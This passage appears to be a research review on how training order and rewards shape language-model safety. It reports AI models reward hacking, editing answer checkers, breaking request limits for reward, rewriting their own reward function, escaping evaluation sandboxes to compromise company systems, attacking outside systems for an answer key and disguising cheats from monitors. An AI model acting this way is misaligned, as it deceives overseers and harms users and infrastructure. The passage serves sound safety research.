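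Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI compares the problem to an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning to recognise signs of disease. Such a classifier looks correct in training. A language model can likewise learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, and people may not notice until that differs from what the user wants.

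Harm during training still matters when the model uses live tools, for example to send messages, spend money or change a database that people rely on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, notes that a deployed web agent gaming its reward may take an irreversible action on a real user's behalf.

Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, in July 2026, several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations, not training, but a training sandbox could fail in the same way. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

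The earlier methods apply with little change to agents with live tools. A designer could first limit the agent to reading files, then let it make changes that people can undo, and only later let it send or delete anything.

### Preference data in order of difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested a curriculum called Staged-Competence. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed collection of prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. DPO makes the safe response more likely relative to the unsafe one. The model doesn't learn by trial and error and takes no actions during this training, so there is no harm in training to reduce. The experiment tests only whether the order of the data affects the safety of the finished model.

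The model's own answers determine the difficulty. Before training, the model answers every prompt, and a program measures how similar its answer is to each of the two responses:

m = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, m is 0.5 and the pair counts as easy; if they are 0.4 and 0.7, m is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard. People therefore don't choose the order, but they still have to check the data. Kumar and colleagues used two public collections. In one, 82% of the responses marked as preferable were unsafe, so they had another language model filter these out.

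Staged-Competence divides the sorted pairs into three stages. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones more and more slowly. DPO penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and Staged-Competence replaces this copy with the current model after each stage.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions without their built-in safeguards. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts, averaged over the three models and three test collections:

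| Order of training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Random | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random within each | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, no stages | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points. It also reduced the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get around a model's safety training) from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models kept their general abilities almost unchanged and rarely refused harmless requests.

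Sorting the data from easy to hard accounts for only 4.2 of the 13.6 points. The growing pool contributed more, but it also repeats the easy pairs more often, which may explain some of its benefit.

Staged-Competence with 75% of the data was at least as safe as random-order training on all of it. This comparison used two models, with one training run for each. With half the data, only one of the two models was still safer. When Kumar and colleagues started from models that still had their safeguards, there were few harmful responses left to prevent.

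### Learning to respect permissions

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned by trial and error to carry out office and software tasks with simulated tools. In one task, it had to complete computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing stopped the model from exceeding the limit to get more work done. The model could always finish the task within the rules, but it could earn a higher reward by breaking them.

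One version of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another lost a point if it had broken a rule at any time during the attempt. Shen tested each version 48 times with limited permission and 48 times with expanded permission:

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely, limited permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Gained reward by breaking the rules, limited permission | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
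| Share of possible work done, expanded permission | 83% | 100% | 97% |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt with limited permission, so the differences in the first row come entirely from broken rules. The model trained with the penalty also used the extra requests when it had permission, so it had not simply learned to avoid them.

Shen did not compare different orders of tasks. The closest evidence concerns when the penalty begins. With the penalty applied from the start, the model broke a rule in 4 of 48 attempts. When Shen added the penalty after training on task reward alone, the model still broke a rule in 34 of 48, compared with 44 for a model that continued without it. The early and late versions had different training histories and test sets, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

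Mixing in harmless tasks only delayed the problem. After the same amount of training, a model trained on a tempting task a quarter of the time broke the rules for profit in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on that task. With further training on the same mixture, the first model's rate rose to 97.9%.

### Safety first or last

Developers differ on when to train for safety. *What Broke & Why* recommends doing it before reinforcement learning on task reward, because that stage would otherwise sacrifice safeguards for a slightly higher completion rate. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers instead added safety data in the later stages of reinforcement learning.

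Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tried both orders on four small models that used simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without saying by how much. A safe agent asks, while an unsafe one guesses. Plaut measured how much of the first stage's effect survived the second:

persistence = (safety first, then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

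where each term is a safety score. If the three scores were 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.8/1.0 = 80%. On average, 84% of the gain in safety survived helpfulness training. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

Training for safety first therefore produced somewhat more helpful models that kept most of their safety. However, neither order, nor training on both goals at once, produced models that were both very safe and very helpful. Plaut used DPO and could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. In Shen's experiment, where breaking rules earned a higher reward, training on the task alone removed much of the model's initial safe behaviour.

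### A curriculum in cheating

A curriculum can also teach a model to misbehave. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts that some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining the models not to game the early tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

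A sequence of training stages can also teach models to cheat without anyone designing it to. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and an editable file that checked the answers. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then added an earlier stage in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. With this stage added, two of the larger models that had not cheated before did so in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, although another of similar size hardly cheated. Models that had learned to cheat also did so on other programming problems.

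The cheating solutions got into the data because the filter kept every solution that passed the check. A test for advancing to the next stage has the same weakness if it relies on a score the student can manipulate.

At a larger scale, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*). In simulated tests, the model then attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem.

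Reward hacking does not always lead to such broad misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up an earlier result from Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found only some of the same effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several ways to cheat and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar tasks, but it did not become more broadly misaligned.

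### Delaying or containing reward hacking

The order of tasks can affect when cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a loophole that let the models write their own tests. They recorded the onset of hacking, the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. To avoid a full training run for every possible order, they built a simulator that predicts how cheating spreads from one problem to others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, which together used less computing time than three runs of the larger model they wanted to train.

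The researchers then designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in the simulator and tried them in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than under four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. This method resembles the combination of human curricula and learned models of danger described in the previous section. It only delays hacking, so developers still have to stop training in time or close the loophole.

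Under one standard order, from easy to hard, hacking became dominant earlier than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete much with cheating.

Another approach is to allow some cheating but limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an explicit instruction to cheat, so a model that cheats is following instructions. Anthropic reports in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that a model trained this way on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained with such prompts did learn to hack, but they otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Training on documents that described hacking as acceptable did not give the same protection, even though the models came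 to endorse that view.

None of these remedies is complete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide bad behaviour until a particular context triggers it. Deng and colleagues note that penalising the cheats a monitor detects can backfire, because models may learn to disguise them. Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for loopholes and monitoring the attempts, with inoculation prompting as a second defence against whatever gets through.

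### Which premises survive

The premise that an agent does most of its harm while incompetent fails when harm earns reward, as in reward hacking. Shen's model, for example, broke more rules as it became better at its work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a classic set of grid worlds for testing safety. Leading language models earned high rewards there but did poorly on hidden safety goals, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The premise may still hold for blunders, such as deleting the wrong file.

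A sandbox makes practice safer, but it only protects the outside world. The model can still learn bad habits if a practice task rewards cheating, and developers find it harder to close every loophole as their training environments grow more complex.

The finding that carries over best to language models is that habits learned in training transfer to new tasks, whether the habits are good or bad. Shen's model was trained with the penalty on two kinds of resource task, then tested on unfamiliar tasks in which the approval rules changed partway through. It completed 89.1% of these safely, compared with 53.1% after training on task reward alone and 67% before any training.

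The premise that people can recognise safe practice conditions is much weaker for language models. A loophole in a grader is harder to see than a wet patch on the floor, and may go unnoticed until a model exploits it. Knowing how often a model cheats at the start is not enough either, because Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial rate did not necessarily mean cheating took over sooner, and that the problems most likely to spread cheating were not simply those with the most frequent failures. People can still design the order of training, but they need trial runs or a simulator to find out which order is safe.
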